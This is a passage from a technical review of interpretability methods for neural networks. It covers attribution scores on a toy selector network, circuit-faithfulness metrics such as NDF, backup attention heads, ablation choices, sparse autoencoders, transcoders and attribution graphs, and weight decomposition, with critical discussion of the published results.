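Integrated gradients succeed only when both address bits are 1, because an address bit of 0 equals its reference value. When the output is 0, all the scores from both methods are zero.

### Does the model use only the planted cue?

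Another way to get a known answer is to plant a shortcut in the training data, such as a watermark that appears only on images of one class. A good explanation should then highlight the watermark, but the network may also rely on other features. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) describes a classifier of smiling and non-smiling faces that learned to exploit a watermark. In one image, the LRP map also highlighted the person's mouth. If the network used both, a test that counted only the watermark as correct would penalise an accurate explanation.

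For example, suppose we add a seventh bit, w, to the selector's training data, and w always equals the correct output. A network could output the average of w and the selected data bit and be right on every training input. Flipping either bit alone would change the output by ½. An explanation that attributed the output to w alone would match the planted answer but be wrong about the network.

The same problem affects the paired photographs. Yona and Greenfeld argue that a network can reach high accuracy only by using one object and ignoring the other. But a network could also work by elimination, recognising the baboon to identify the other photograph as the one that determines the label. The baboon would then be real evidence, much like the selector's address bits. Hooker and colleagues' synthetic data had a related flaw, since the best model also used the supposedly uninformative features.

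An evaluator can test whether the model relies on a planted cue by adding or removing the cue while leaving the rest of the input unchanged. If the output follows the cue regardless of the other features, the cue is the correct explanation of the model's output. If the output follows it only part of the time, the explanation should include other features too.

### From test cases to ordinary models

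Even when the correct explanation is known, a method's results on one network may not carry over to another that computes the same function. A second four-unit network computes the selector's function by detecting zeros instead of ones. It starts from 1 and subtracts ReLU(a1 − a2 − d2) for address (1,0), with a similar term for each of the other addresses. The two networks agree on all 64 inputs, but the gradient's results are reversed. It now gives the right features for all 32 inputs with output 0 and scores of zero for all 32 with output 1, including the example input.

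Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, warns that results on data with known explanations don't necessarily generalise to the real data a user cares about. One of her examples is a popular test for graph networks, in which a small pattern of connections planted in a random graph determines the label. Planted cues are usually compact and separate from the rest of the input. A dense network trained on ordinary photographs may instead combine faint evidence from the whole image, and testing whether a method can find a watermark in one corner doesn't test whether it can identify such evidence. Evaluators can narrow the gap by training a network of the same design on the same kind of data, with planted cues that resemble the ones they suspect the original network uses.

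## Can one output be traced to a few internal parts?

Most of the explanations so far are in terms of input features. To explain one output by the network's internal parts, researchers look for a small subnetwork that is enough to produce it. They first tried this on image classifiers, switching off as many hidden units as possible without changing the prediction for one image. On VGG-16, one early method could switch off about 87% of the units.

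*Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) showed that the units left after pruning may not have contributed to the original prediction. Switching off a unit changes what later layers receive, which can turn on units that were off when the network ran normally. Something similar happens in the selector if we cut connections. When the address is (1,0) and all four data bits are 1, only h2 is active. If we delete h2 and cut the connection from a1 to h0, the output is still 1, but it now comes from h0. Khakzar and colleagues wrote a deliberately bad pruning procedure that removes only active units. Of the 10% of units it kept, about 69% had been off in the original run. They instead propose scoring each unit by its activation times its gradient, or by integrated gradients, and keeping the units with the highest scores. A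 unit that was off scores zero, so it can't displace one that contributed.

*SPADE* (Soltani Moakhar, Iofinova and colleagues, 2023) prunes a network for one image to get a better saliency map. It makes altered copies of the image (cropped, partly masked or recoloured) and looks for sparse weights in each layer that nearly reproduce the layer's original outputs on all of them. A standard attribution method then runs on the pruned network. On images with a planted emoji that caused a misclassification, pruning raised the average accuracy of ten methods from 91.0% to 96.6%, measured by how often a pixel in the emoji outranks one outside it. The researchers had also used planted emojis to decide how much to prune each layer, so ordinary images are a more independent test. On those, a faster version of SPADE raised the average insertion area from 0.442 to 0.472, though LIME's score fell from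 0.732 to 0.654. SPADE isn't meant to trace how the network reached its answer.

### Scoring edges for one prompt

In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) search a language model for a query circuit, a set of edges that should account for the model's answer to one prompt, whether that answer is right or wrong. They search the original model, not a sparser substitute trained to imitate it.

The method needs a corrupted version of the prompt that omits the information the answer depends on. For a multiple-choice question, Wu and Barez keep the options and replace the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" The direct way to score an edge is patching. They run the model on the original prompt, give that one edge its value from the corrupted prompt, and record how much the margin for the correct answer changes. But every edge needs its own runs, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small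 model from Meta, has 386,713 edges. On GPT-2 Large, a patching method took about five hours for one prompt.

Integrated gradients estimate all the scores together, in under ten seconds in the same comparison. The input moves in K small steps from the corrupted prompt's word vectors, z′, to the original's, z, and the score of edge e is

$$a_e = (e-e')\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_e\, m\Big(z'+\tfrac{k}{K}(z-z')\Big)$$

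where e and e′ are the edge's values on the original and corrupted prompts, and ∇_e m is the gradient of the margin with respect to that edge.

Neither kind of score shows how edges act together. In the selector, let the all-zero input be the corrupted version of a = (1,0), d = (0,0,1,0). Patching either the edge from a1 to h2 or the edge from d2 to h2 lowers the output by 1. Patching both also lowers it by 1, not 2. Integrated gradients give each edge ½, the same misleading split as for the features a1 and d2.

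Scores from a single prompt are also noisy, because an edge that carries irrelevant information can still have a steep gradient on that prompt. Averaging over a dataset reduces this noise. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, one circuit of 1,000 edges for the whole dataset recovered about 65% of the model's performance, while separate circuits of that size for each prompt recovered less than 50% on average. If the scores were accurate, we would expect the separate circuits to do better, since each has less to explain. On multiple-choice questions, taking more steps in the integrated gradients didn't help.

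### A bounded score

The usual normalised score becomes unstable when computed on a single question. Wu and Barez give three examples from a set of marketing questions. The margin here is the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones.

| | Model's margin | Margin on corrupted prompt | Circuit's margin | Normalised score | Bounded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
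| Question 1, 5,000 edges | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0 |
| Question 2, 250,000 edges | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| Question 3, 5,000 edges | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0 |

(The published margins are rounded, so recomputing the normalised scores from them gives slightly different values.)

On question 1, including the question raises the model's margin by only 0.12, and the circuit's margin is 0.14 higher than the model's. The circuit therefore scores 2.15, although it favours the right option and the model favours the wrong ones, so a higher score does not always mean a better match. On question 2, the model's margin is larger without the question, so both differences in the score are negative and a circuit with too small a margin scores above 1.

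Their replacement, Normalized Deviation Faithfulness (NDF), measures the distance from the model's margin in either direction:

$$\mathrm{NDF}(C) = 1-\min\left(\left|\frac{m(G)-m(C)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

As before, G is the full model and C is the circuit, but m(∅) is now the model's margin on the corrupted prompt. The score is 1 if the circuit's margin equals the model's, and 0 if the two differ by at least as much as corrupting the prompt changes the model's margin. The selector's circuit {h2}, which had a normalised score of 1.75 when averages replaced the other units, would get 0.25.

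NDF bounds the score but still divides by the same small number. An error of 0.14 is enough to reduce the score on question 1 to 0, but the same error on question 3 would give a score of 0.67. So an NDF of 0 on one question doesn't always mean the circuit's output is far from the model's.

### The best of ten circuits

Wu and Barez noticed that when a prompt's own circuit failed, a circuit found on a paraphrase sometimes worked. They had a language model write nine paraphrases of each multiple-choice question, scored the edges on all ten versions, and built ten circuits of the same size. They then used best-of-N sampling, running each circuit on the original question and keeping the one with the highest NDF.

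On nine subjects from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, winning circuits with 5,000 edges (1.3% of the model's edges) had an average NDF of about 0.6. Circuits found from the original question alone needed 200,000 edges, over half the total, to do as well. On astronomy questions, they needed about 100,000 edges (25.9%) to beat randomly chosen edges. Averaging the edge scores over all ten versions was no better than using the original alone, so the improvement comes from choosing among circuits rather than from pooling the paraphrases.

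The published score is also the score used to choose the winning circuit, on the same question. Running that circuit still shows that a small circuit can nearly reproduce the model's margin. But choosing it this way weakens the inference that the model relies on those edges. If each of ten circuits independently had a 10% chance of landing near the model's margin by luck, the best of them would do so about 65% of the time.

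The best of ten random circuits scored only about 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges, so luck with random edges can't explain the result. This is a weak comparison, though, because most small random circuits contain few of the edges that matter. Wu and Barez also added noise to the original question's edge scores, or swapped 10% or 30% of its circuit's edges for random ones, and then took the best of ten. Both methods could find small circuits with good scores on the astronomy questions, though paraphrases worked better. Some of the gain therefore seems to come from trying variations and keeping the best, however the variations are produced.

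The competing circuits partly overlap. For one name prompt, Wu and Barez compared seven circuits of 500 edges: one for the whole task, one from the prompt itself and five from its paraphrases. All seven shared 66 edges. A cleaner test would select the best-scoring circuits using one corrupted version of the question and report their scores using another.

One experiment instead tests whether the circuits can help reduce gender bias. Wu and Barez took 32 sentences on which GPT-2 Small had a strong gender bias and used a sparse dictionary to find gender-related features in the best and worst of ten circuits. Switching off the features from the best circuits reduced the gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she" by 0.063, from an initial 0.54. Switching off those from the worst reduced it by 0.011. Circuits with a higher NDF were more useful here, but even with the best, nearly nine tenths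 of the bias remained.

### What a score of 0.6 leaves out

A score of 0.6 means that the circuit's margin misses the model's by 40% of the difference that the question makes, not that the circuit contains 60% of the model's reasoning. An average of 0.6 could come from circuits that all miss by that much, or from a mixture of perfect matches and complete failures. Random circuits score 0.1–0.2 on these questions, so a score of 0.6 is a gain of 0.4–0.5 over chance.

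Because the margin is a single number, a circuit could also match it while ranking the three wrong options differently from the model. On a medical question that Wu and Barez use to illustrate their method, the circuit gives the same answer as the model but assigns it a probability of 0.56 rather than 0.81.

A circuit with 5,000 edges is a small share of the model but too large for anyone to read as an explanation, and Wu and Barez acknowledge that even hundreds of edges are hard to inspect. The prompt-specific circuits that Franco and colleagues trace are much smaller, averaging 154 edges for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small and 7 for choosing a pronoun in Google's Gemma-2 2B. But the two kinds of circuit aren't directly comparable, because the edges in these smaller circuits explain why attention heads attend where they do and don't have to reproduce the final margin.

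### Sufficient, necessary and minimal

NDF tests whether a circuit is *sufficient*, meaning that it can produce the model's behaviour with everything else ablated. A circuit is *necessary* if ablating it destroys the behaviour, and *minimal* if it has no superfluous parts. Wang, Variengien and colleagues made these criteria familiar in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), using a circuit of 26 attention heads for indirect object identification that they found by hand in GPT-2 Small. They also tested whether the circuit was *complete*. This test involves knocking out the same random parts of the circuit in both the circuit and the full model (*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, 2024). If the two then behave differently, the circuit probably lacks something that the model uses.

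A part can be sufficient without being necessary if the network has a backup. Suppose we give the selector another unit, which computes ReLU(d2 + a1 − a2 − 1 − h2), and add its value to the output. At the usual example input, h2 is 1 and the new unit is off. If we delete h2, the new unit switches on and the output stays at 1. If we tested h2 only by removing it alone, we would conclude that it does nothing. But if we hold the new unit at its normal value of 0, deleting h2 lowers the output to 0.

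GPT-2 Small has backups of this kind. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) compared the heads that normally copy the right name with backups that take over when those heads fail. Patching the main heads lowered the margin by only 0.14, while patching the backups lowered it by 0.74. The researchers then held varying sets of later heads at their normal values so that they couldn't compensate. With those heads held fixed, the average effect was 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups. Since most edge-scoring methods change one part at a time, they can easily rank a backup above the part it backs up.

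Chen and colleagues found three edges for indirect object identification. With every other edge set to zero, the model still gets 86.7% of prompts right. Removing any one of the three from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowers it to about 31%.

Wu and Barez tested whether each query circuit was necessary by removing it and running the rest of the model, which had an NDF of 0.1–0.2. But removing circuits found by the weaker methods gave equally low scores, so this test can't show that the circuits found by the stronger methods contain the right edges. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) found that, in a model built to be sparse, a median of 12 hidden units was enough to reach 95% of the model's probability for the next word. For some prompts, removing the small circuit left much of that probability intact.

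*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that circuits are rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at the same time. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) uses statistical versions of these criteria to test whether the circuit and the model are equally likely to outperform each other, whether the model without the circuit still carries information about its original performance, and whether removing an edge makes a significant difference. The last test is repeated for many edges, so it needs a correction for results that look significant by chance.

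### Does the circuit make the same mistakes?

A circuit can pass a test of sufficiency by being good at the task, even if it doesn't behave like the model. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* by looking separately at prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. On indirect object identification, GPT-2 Small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 test prompts, so a circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model on more than 99% of them.

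The table shows how often four circuits, under mean ablation, gave the same name as the model. The last two columns compare errors with correct answers on which the model was about equally uncertain.

| Circuit | Normalised score | Model right | Model wrong | Model right, matched | Model wrong, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand, 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% | 94.9% | 14.8% |
| Edges deleted one by one, 402 edges | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.1% | 11.3% |
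| Integrated gradients, 6,498 edges | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% | 81.9% | 42.4% |
| Learned choice of edges, about 260 edges | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.0% | 11.1% |

With only two names to choose from, a coin flip would match half of the model's errors. All four circuits match fewer than half, because they tend to give the correct name where the model doesn't. The target for all three automatic searches was the model's full output probabilities, not the right answers, so a target biased toward right answers can't be the reason.

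Zhang and colleagues included the matched columns because models tend to make mistakes when the margin between answers is small, and any small disturbance can then flip the choice. They paired 805 of the 884 errors with correct answers that had nearly the same margin. Matching narrowed the gap for the integrated-gradients circuit from 57 points to 40 and made little difference for the other circuits.

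Matching mattered more on science questions. A circuit with 2% of Llama-3.1-8B's edges agreed with 80.0% of all the model's correct answers, but with only 46.7% of the matched ones, compared with 54.9% of its errors. The circuit had appeared worse on errors because it was worse on close calls. On an easier set, circuits with 5–20% of Gemma-2 2B's edges still had a gap of 15–21 points. Circuits often reproduce errors poorly, but not always. When the task was to complete the documentation for Python functions, one circuit reproduced errors slightly more often than correct answers (69.4% against 65.6%).

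To find out what the hand-built circuit lacked, Zhang and colleagues searched for attention heads to restore at particular word positions. They tested the resulting 63 additions on 26,000 new prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong. Agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of similar structure raised agreement on errors to 17–41%. Tilting the original circuit's output towards the wrong name raised it to 20.4%, with the same loss of agreement on correct answers. These controls make it unlikely that the larger circuit improved just by making more mistakes. But the additions bring in about 62 more head outputs per prompt than the original 26, so explaining the errors took a circuit more than three times as large.

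The added heads may also explain why the model goes wrong. In one prompt, Sara and Courtney go to the hospital, and the model should complete "Courtney gave a bone to" with "Sara", but it chooses "Courtney". Zhang and colleagues changed what the added heads read from the object's position to what they would have read if the object had been a snack. This corrected 107 of the 137 errors that the larger circuit had newly reproduced. The object shouldn't affect which person receives it, but in these prompts it did. Someone who used the 26-head circuit to debug the model would miss this effect.

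NDF partly avoids this problem because it compares the circuit with the model, not with the correct answer. On question 1, it gives zero to a circuit that favours the right option when the model favours the wrong ones. But it doesn't check which wrong option the circuit favours, a check that Zhang and colleagues require. They treat matching the model's errors as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation, since a circuit could reach the same wrong answer through a different computation.

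### What replaces the rest of the model

All these results depend on how the researchers ablate the other parts. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* identifies six choices: how finely to divide the model; whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths; what values to put in; which word positions to change; whether to destroy information or restore it; and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else.

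The 26-head circuit recovered 87% of the model's margin in its original test, which ablated the other heads by replacing them with averages. Testing the circuit's edges at the specified word positions instead gave a median well above 100%. Ablating at every position lowered the scores. Averaging each prompt's percentage gave a much higher result than dividing the average margins. Scores for individual prompts varied widely, with outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. So a circuit that works for a task on average may be a poor explanation of one output.

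Zhang and colleagues saw similar shifts when they used values from single prompts instead of averages. The 26-head circuit's normalised score fell from 0.96 to 0.64. Its agreement on errors rose from 15.2% to 40.6%, but its agreement on correct answers fell to 91.2%. The choice of values also affects circuit size. With the same search method and threshold, Chen and colleagues got circuits averaging 353 edges using values from other prompts and 2,195 using zeros.

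*Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* uses a tiny transformer compiled from a known program to show why there may be no single correct circuit. The transformer computes the share of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its edges carries only the position of each character. Replacing the edge's values with zeros destroys that information, so under zero ablation the edge belongs in the circuit. Replacing them with values from another input preserves the information, because positions are the same in every input, so the edge can be left out. Which circuit is correct depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task.

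For a single multiple-choice question, the choice of corrupted prompt plays the same role. An earlier benchmark changed the option labels from letters to numbers, and Wu and Barez argue that the resulting circuits mostly contain edges for matching labels. They instead remove the question, so their circuits should contain the edges that connect the question to the options. A clinician who wants to know why a model chose one diagnosis needs this second kind of circuit. But it can still omit anything the model does the same way with and without the question, such as recognising that the answer should be a single letter.

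## What is lost when a dense network is rewritten in sparse parts?

The circuits in the last section consist of parts of a language model's architecture, such as attention heads and single hidden units. These parts often have several unrelated roles, so naming one may explain little. Many researchers therefore rewrite the network in new parts, chosen so that few are active on any given input and each has a recognisable role. The rewritten network never quite matches the original, so an accurate explanation of the rewritten network can be wrong about the original.

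### Why single units can mislead

The selector's four hidden units are unusually easy to read, since each responds to one address. Suppose the network instead passed them on in a mixture:

$$n_1=\tfrac12(h_0+h_1+h_2+h_3),\qquad n_2=\tfrac12(h_0-h_1+h_2-h_3)$$

$$n_3=\tfrac12(h_0+h_1-h_2-h_3),\qquad n_4=\tfrac12(h_0-h_1-h_2+h_3)$$

At the example input, a = (1,0), d = (0,0,1,0), only h2 is on, but the mixed values are (½, ½, −½, −½). All four are non-zero, and each responds to all four addresses. Together they are 1 times the direction (½, ½, −½, −½), which represents h2. An explanation of this input therefore needs four items if it uses units, but only one if it uses directions.

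A layer can also represent more concepts than it has units, which is called superposition. Three concepts fit into two units if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When one concept is present with strength 1, reading along its own direction gives 1, and reading along either of the others gives −½, which a ReLU turns into 0. When two are present with strength 1, both readings are ½, so the arrangement works only if concepts rarely occur together. Shi, Li and colleagues point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) that a unit responding to several concepts doesn't prove that a network uses superposition, because mixing alone can cause this.

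### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a sparse dictionary for one layer of a larger one. Given the layer's values x, it computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ux+b), \qquad \hat x = Dz + c$$

Each column of D is a direction, and z says how strongly each direction is active on this input. There are usually many times more directions than units in the layer. Training minimises

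$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j\Big]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises activity, which pushes most of the z values to zero.

The penalty also shrinks the values that remain. If x is a single direction of length 1, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the autoencoder gives z = 0.9 instead of 1. A popular alternative drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest values, but it uses the same number of directions for simple and complicated inputs.

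The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of directions active per token (a word or word fragment). For fidelity, researchers often insert x̂ into the model in place of x and see how much worse it predicts text. If C is the model's prediction loss,

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1-\frac{C(\hat x)-C(x)}{C(0)-C(x)}$$

where C(0) is the loss with the layer's values set to zero. Some researchers use averages instead of zeros, and the two versions aren't comparable.

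This measure can give a poor reconstruction a high score, because zeroing a layer damages a model so badly. If the loss is 3 normally, 3.35 with the reconstruction and 10 with zeros, the score is 95%. A stricter measure is the share of its training compute the model would have needed to predict as well as it does with the reconstruction. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites a sparse autoencoder with 16 million directions for one layer of OpenAI's GPT-4. When the autoencoder replaced that layer, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as it had after 10% of its training compute.

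### More directions, less error

Reconstruction improves as more directions are active. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies two networks that summarise satellite data, the number of active directions mattered far more than the size of the dictionary. With 16 active, enlarging the dictionary from 512 directions to 2,048 changed the share of variance explained by less than 0.01. On one of the networks, 16 learned directions left 8.4% of the variance unexplained, compared with 47% for 16 chosen from a random dictionary.

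For language models, dictionary size matters more. Shi and colleagues report a curve fitted to sparse autoencoders for one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B. For a dictionary of w directions, the unexplained share of the variance is 0.186 + 2.708 w^(−0.317), which gives 31% for 16,000 directions and 22% for a million. On this curve, an infinitely large dictionary would still leave 18.6% unexplained, though this extrapolates far beyond the dictionaries anyone has trained.

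These curves measure variance, which doesn't always reflect how much something affects the output. Shi and colleagues describe an autoencoder that used 593 directions to represent a part of a layer's values that varied a great deal but barely affected the output. An autoencoder also trained to preserve the model's output used only two. In another experiment, researchers split the internal representation of a concept into a small component, with 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. Replacing the small component with that of another concept put the other concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the remainder.

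The sparsity penalty can also hide information the model has. Suppose one direction is active for words that begin with S and another for the word "short". The penalty is lower if the direction for "short" also encodes "begins with S" and the general direction stays off for that word, and the reconstruction is equally good. Shi and colleagues describe a case in Gemma 2 2B where this seems to have happened. The direction for words beginning with S was off for "short", but removing the direction for "short" sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. Someone who read only the labels of the active directions would conclude that the model hadn't used the spelling.

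A dictionary also depends on its training run. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the same autoencoder, trained twice on the same data, can yield different concepts. The extent of the difference varies, and in one GPT-2 comparison that Shi and colleagues cite, 94% of one dictionary's directions had a close match in another's.

### Random controls

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the randomisation check to dictionaries as well. They trained autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with scrambled weights. A language model described each direction, and a test measured how well the description predicted where the direction was active. In many settings, trained and scrambled networks scored similarly.

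The descriptions of the scrambled networks may still be accurate. These networks still pass on information about which word they received, and their directions were mostly active on one or a few particular words. In trained networks, directions in later layers were less tied to single words. So a direction may be easy to describe accurately without reflecting anything the network learned.

Other tests do separate trained networks from random ones. On most measures in *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, dictionaries for a trained model beat those for a random one. The difference is larger when researchers know what the network should represent. Shi and colleagues report that dictionaries for a chess-playing transformer scored 0.85 at reconstructing the board, while those for a random transformer scored 0.01. A simple classifier trained directly on the trained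 model's internal values scored 0.98, so the dictionaries had lost some information about the board.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) instead kept the trained model and made the dictionary random. Its abstract reports that random baselines match fully trained dictionaries, for example scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for descriptions and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. But the closest matches come mainly from a version in which training could move each direction, as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at or above 0.8. A unit-length direction can meet that condition and still have a learned component of length 0.6, which leaves plenty of room to learn in a layer with 2,304 dimensions.

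Completely frozen directions did worse than trained ones, explaining 58% of the variance against 85% and scoring 0.57–0.62 on editing against 0.72–0.74. But they matched trained directions at detecting a concept from the single best direction, probably because almost any concept will correlate by chance with some direction in a dictionary of over 70,000 random ones.

Korznikov and colleagues' experiment with artificial data is stronger evidence against relying on reconstruction. They built values from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four kinds of autoencoder all explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were common, and the missing ones may matter most to someone looking for a rare fault.

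### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes a layer's values but not how the network computes them. A *transcoder* instead imitates an MLP block by predicting the block's output from its input, using a much larger set of hidden units, only a few of which are active at a time.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced all the MLP blocks of an 18-layer language model with one large transcoder. Each transcoder unit reads the model's values at one layer and can write to that layer's block output and every later one. The prediction for layer ℓ is

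$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} D^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

where a^{ℓ′} lists the activity of the units that read at layer ℓ′, and D holds the weights with which they write. The largest version has 10 million units, with 88 active per token on average, and its average reconstruction error is about 11.5%. When this substitute runs by itself, its most likely next token is the same as the original's on 50% of test prompts. These were prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases did not inflate the figure.

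To explain the output for a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add each block's prediction error on that prompt, y − ŷ, back to the substitute as a fixed *error term*. They also freeze the attention patterns at their values in the original model. The substitute then reproduces the original's output exactly, and one unit's influence on another is the first unit's activity times a fixed weight. An *attribution graph* shows these influences as arrows from the words of the prompt, through the transcoder units, to the output. For example, when the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph has one path from each of "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group".

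The error terms are also nodes in the graph, but nothing leads into them, so the graph leaves them unexplained. Two scores measure how large this unexplained part is. The *replacement score* is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the output without passing through an error term. The *completeness score* measures how much of each important node's input comes from something other than error terms, so a partly explained node gets partial credit.

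| Transcoder with 10 million units | Completeness | Replacement | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units write to one layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 steps |
| Units write to all later layers | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 steps |

The replacement score improves far more than the completeness score, and shorter paths could explain nearly all of the difference. If each step independently avoided error terms with a probability equal to the completeness score, a path of 3.7 steps would avoid them entirely 40% of the time, and a path of 2.3 steps 60% of the time.

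But a shorter path can leave out steps that the original network takes. On one prompt about capital cities, the graph with one-layer units contained a chain of seven units about Copenhagen, which the shorter graph reduced to units at the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues also saw units for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other from layer to layer, which the shorter graph can't show. If the original network does this too, the shorter graph is less accurate about the mechanism, despite its better score.

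Full graphs are too big to read, so the researchers prune them. For another acronym prompt, they report the following sizes:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The smallest graph has about a ninth of the nodes of the largest and two thirds of its completeness.

### Faithful to the substitute or to the original?

The exact match between the patched substitute and the original is weak evidence that the substitute is faithful, because the error term guarantees the match. Suppose a transcoder for the selector had learned units for every address except (1,0). At the example input, it would output 0 where the selector outputs 1, and an error term of 1 would correct the patched output. If d2 then changed to 0, the selector's output would fall to 0, but the patched substitute would still output 1 because its error term is fixed.

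Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and its sparse replacement, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew from layer to layer, and the replacement could get the size of the effects badly wrong, more so with larger transcoders. They also ablated individual units' contributions in the original and compared the effects on other units with the graph's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are a good source of hypotheses about the original, but any particular arrow may be wrong.

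A small study by Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, shows why such hypotheses need testing. They gave GPT-2 Small 300 prompts for indirect object identification. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys", compared with 19 of the other 255. The dictionary direction most strongly associated with failure was labeled "cryptographic keys", which suggests that the model had confused two meanings of the word. If so, removing that direction from the model's activations should have raised accuracy on those prompts, but accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. With new random sets of prompts, the model still failed on "the keys", but this direction had the strongest association with failure in only one of five sets.

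### Decomposing the weights

Another approach splits up the network's own weights instead of imitating its layers. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) looks for components that add up to the original weights and are each as simple as possible, with only a few needed on any one input. This method took too much computation and was sensitive to its settings, so *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a successor that takes less computation. The newer method scales the supposedly unneeded components by random amounts and penalises any change in the output.

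The selector splits neatly into components, each made up of one hidden unit's weights. At the example input, only h2's weights are needed. Scaling the weights and biases of the other three units by any factors between 0 and 1, in any combination, leaves the output at 1.

Testing combinations matters because two components can cancel each other out. If one adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, though the model uses both. Random scaling might miss harmful combinations, so Bushnaq and colleagues added an adversary that searches for the scaling that damages the output most. In a post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they say this search seemed important for finding the right nodes, and that this casts some doubt on subnetworks found without the search.

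When applied to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, the method produced 9,972 components in use, of which an average of 205 (2.1%) are needed per token. The table shows how well the model predicts text under different conditions. The last column gives the share of the original model's training compute at which it had the same loss.

| What runs | Prediction loss | Equivalent training |
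|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded components scaled at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only components with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only components with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Nearly all of the loss in performance comes from leaving components out rather than from splitting up the weights, so the components labelled unneeded still do something collectively. When the adversary searched for harmful ways to change these components, the KL divergence between the model's output and the original was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. Deleting all the weight matrices gives 67. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such attacks wouldn't be desirable, but "unneeded" can't mean that every combination of these components is safe to change.

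The method balanced sparsity and performance better than transcoders when each was trained in its usual way, but it had no clear advantage when all the methods were trained for the same objective.

### Sparse weight decomposition

The latest of these methods, from August 2026, requires much less computation. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate each weight matrix W by a product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros:

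$$\min_{A,B}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert hW-hAB\rVert^2 \quad\text{with at most } K \text{ non-zero entries in } A \text{ and } B$$

Here h is the input that the matrix receives on sample text. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few places and writes to a few others. The connections are sparse, but many units may be active on one input.

When the researchers replaced one matrix, the model predicted text as well as it did with the transcoders they trained for comparison, and the replacement required less than 1% as much data. Circuits built from the new units needed fewer connections for the same performance on four tasks in GPT-2 Small, and this was also true in larger models, including one with 27 billion weights. As a control, the researchers split the same GPT-2 matrix exactly into dense factors. Circuits built from those factors needed more connections, partly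 by construction, because every unit in a dense factorisation connects to nearly everything.

Small errors add up when the whole model is rewritten. Replacing all 48 weight matrices of GPT-2 Small gave a prediction loss of 3.90. Further training of the non-zero entries lowered the loss to 3.44. A weight-sparse transformer with the same number of non-zero weights reached a similar loss, 3.45, but needed about 140 times as much text. However, the further training optimizes for predicting text rather than imitating GPT-2, so some of the improvement could come from computing things differently from GPT-2.

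Yan and colleagues score a circuit by dividing its performance by that of the full substitute, not of the original model, GPT-2. A circuit could therefore score 1 and still describe GPT-2 inaccurately. They acknowledge that the circuits are not unique and that the substitute may disagree with the original on some inputs.

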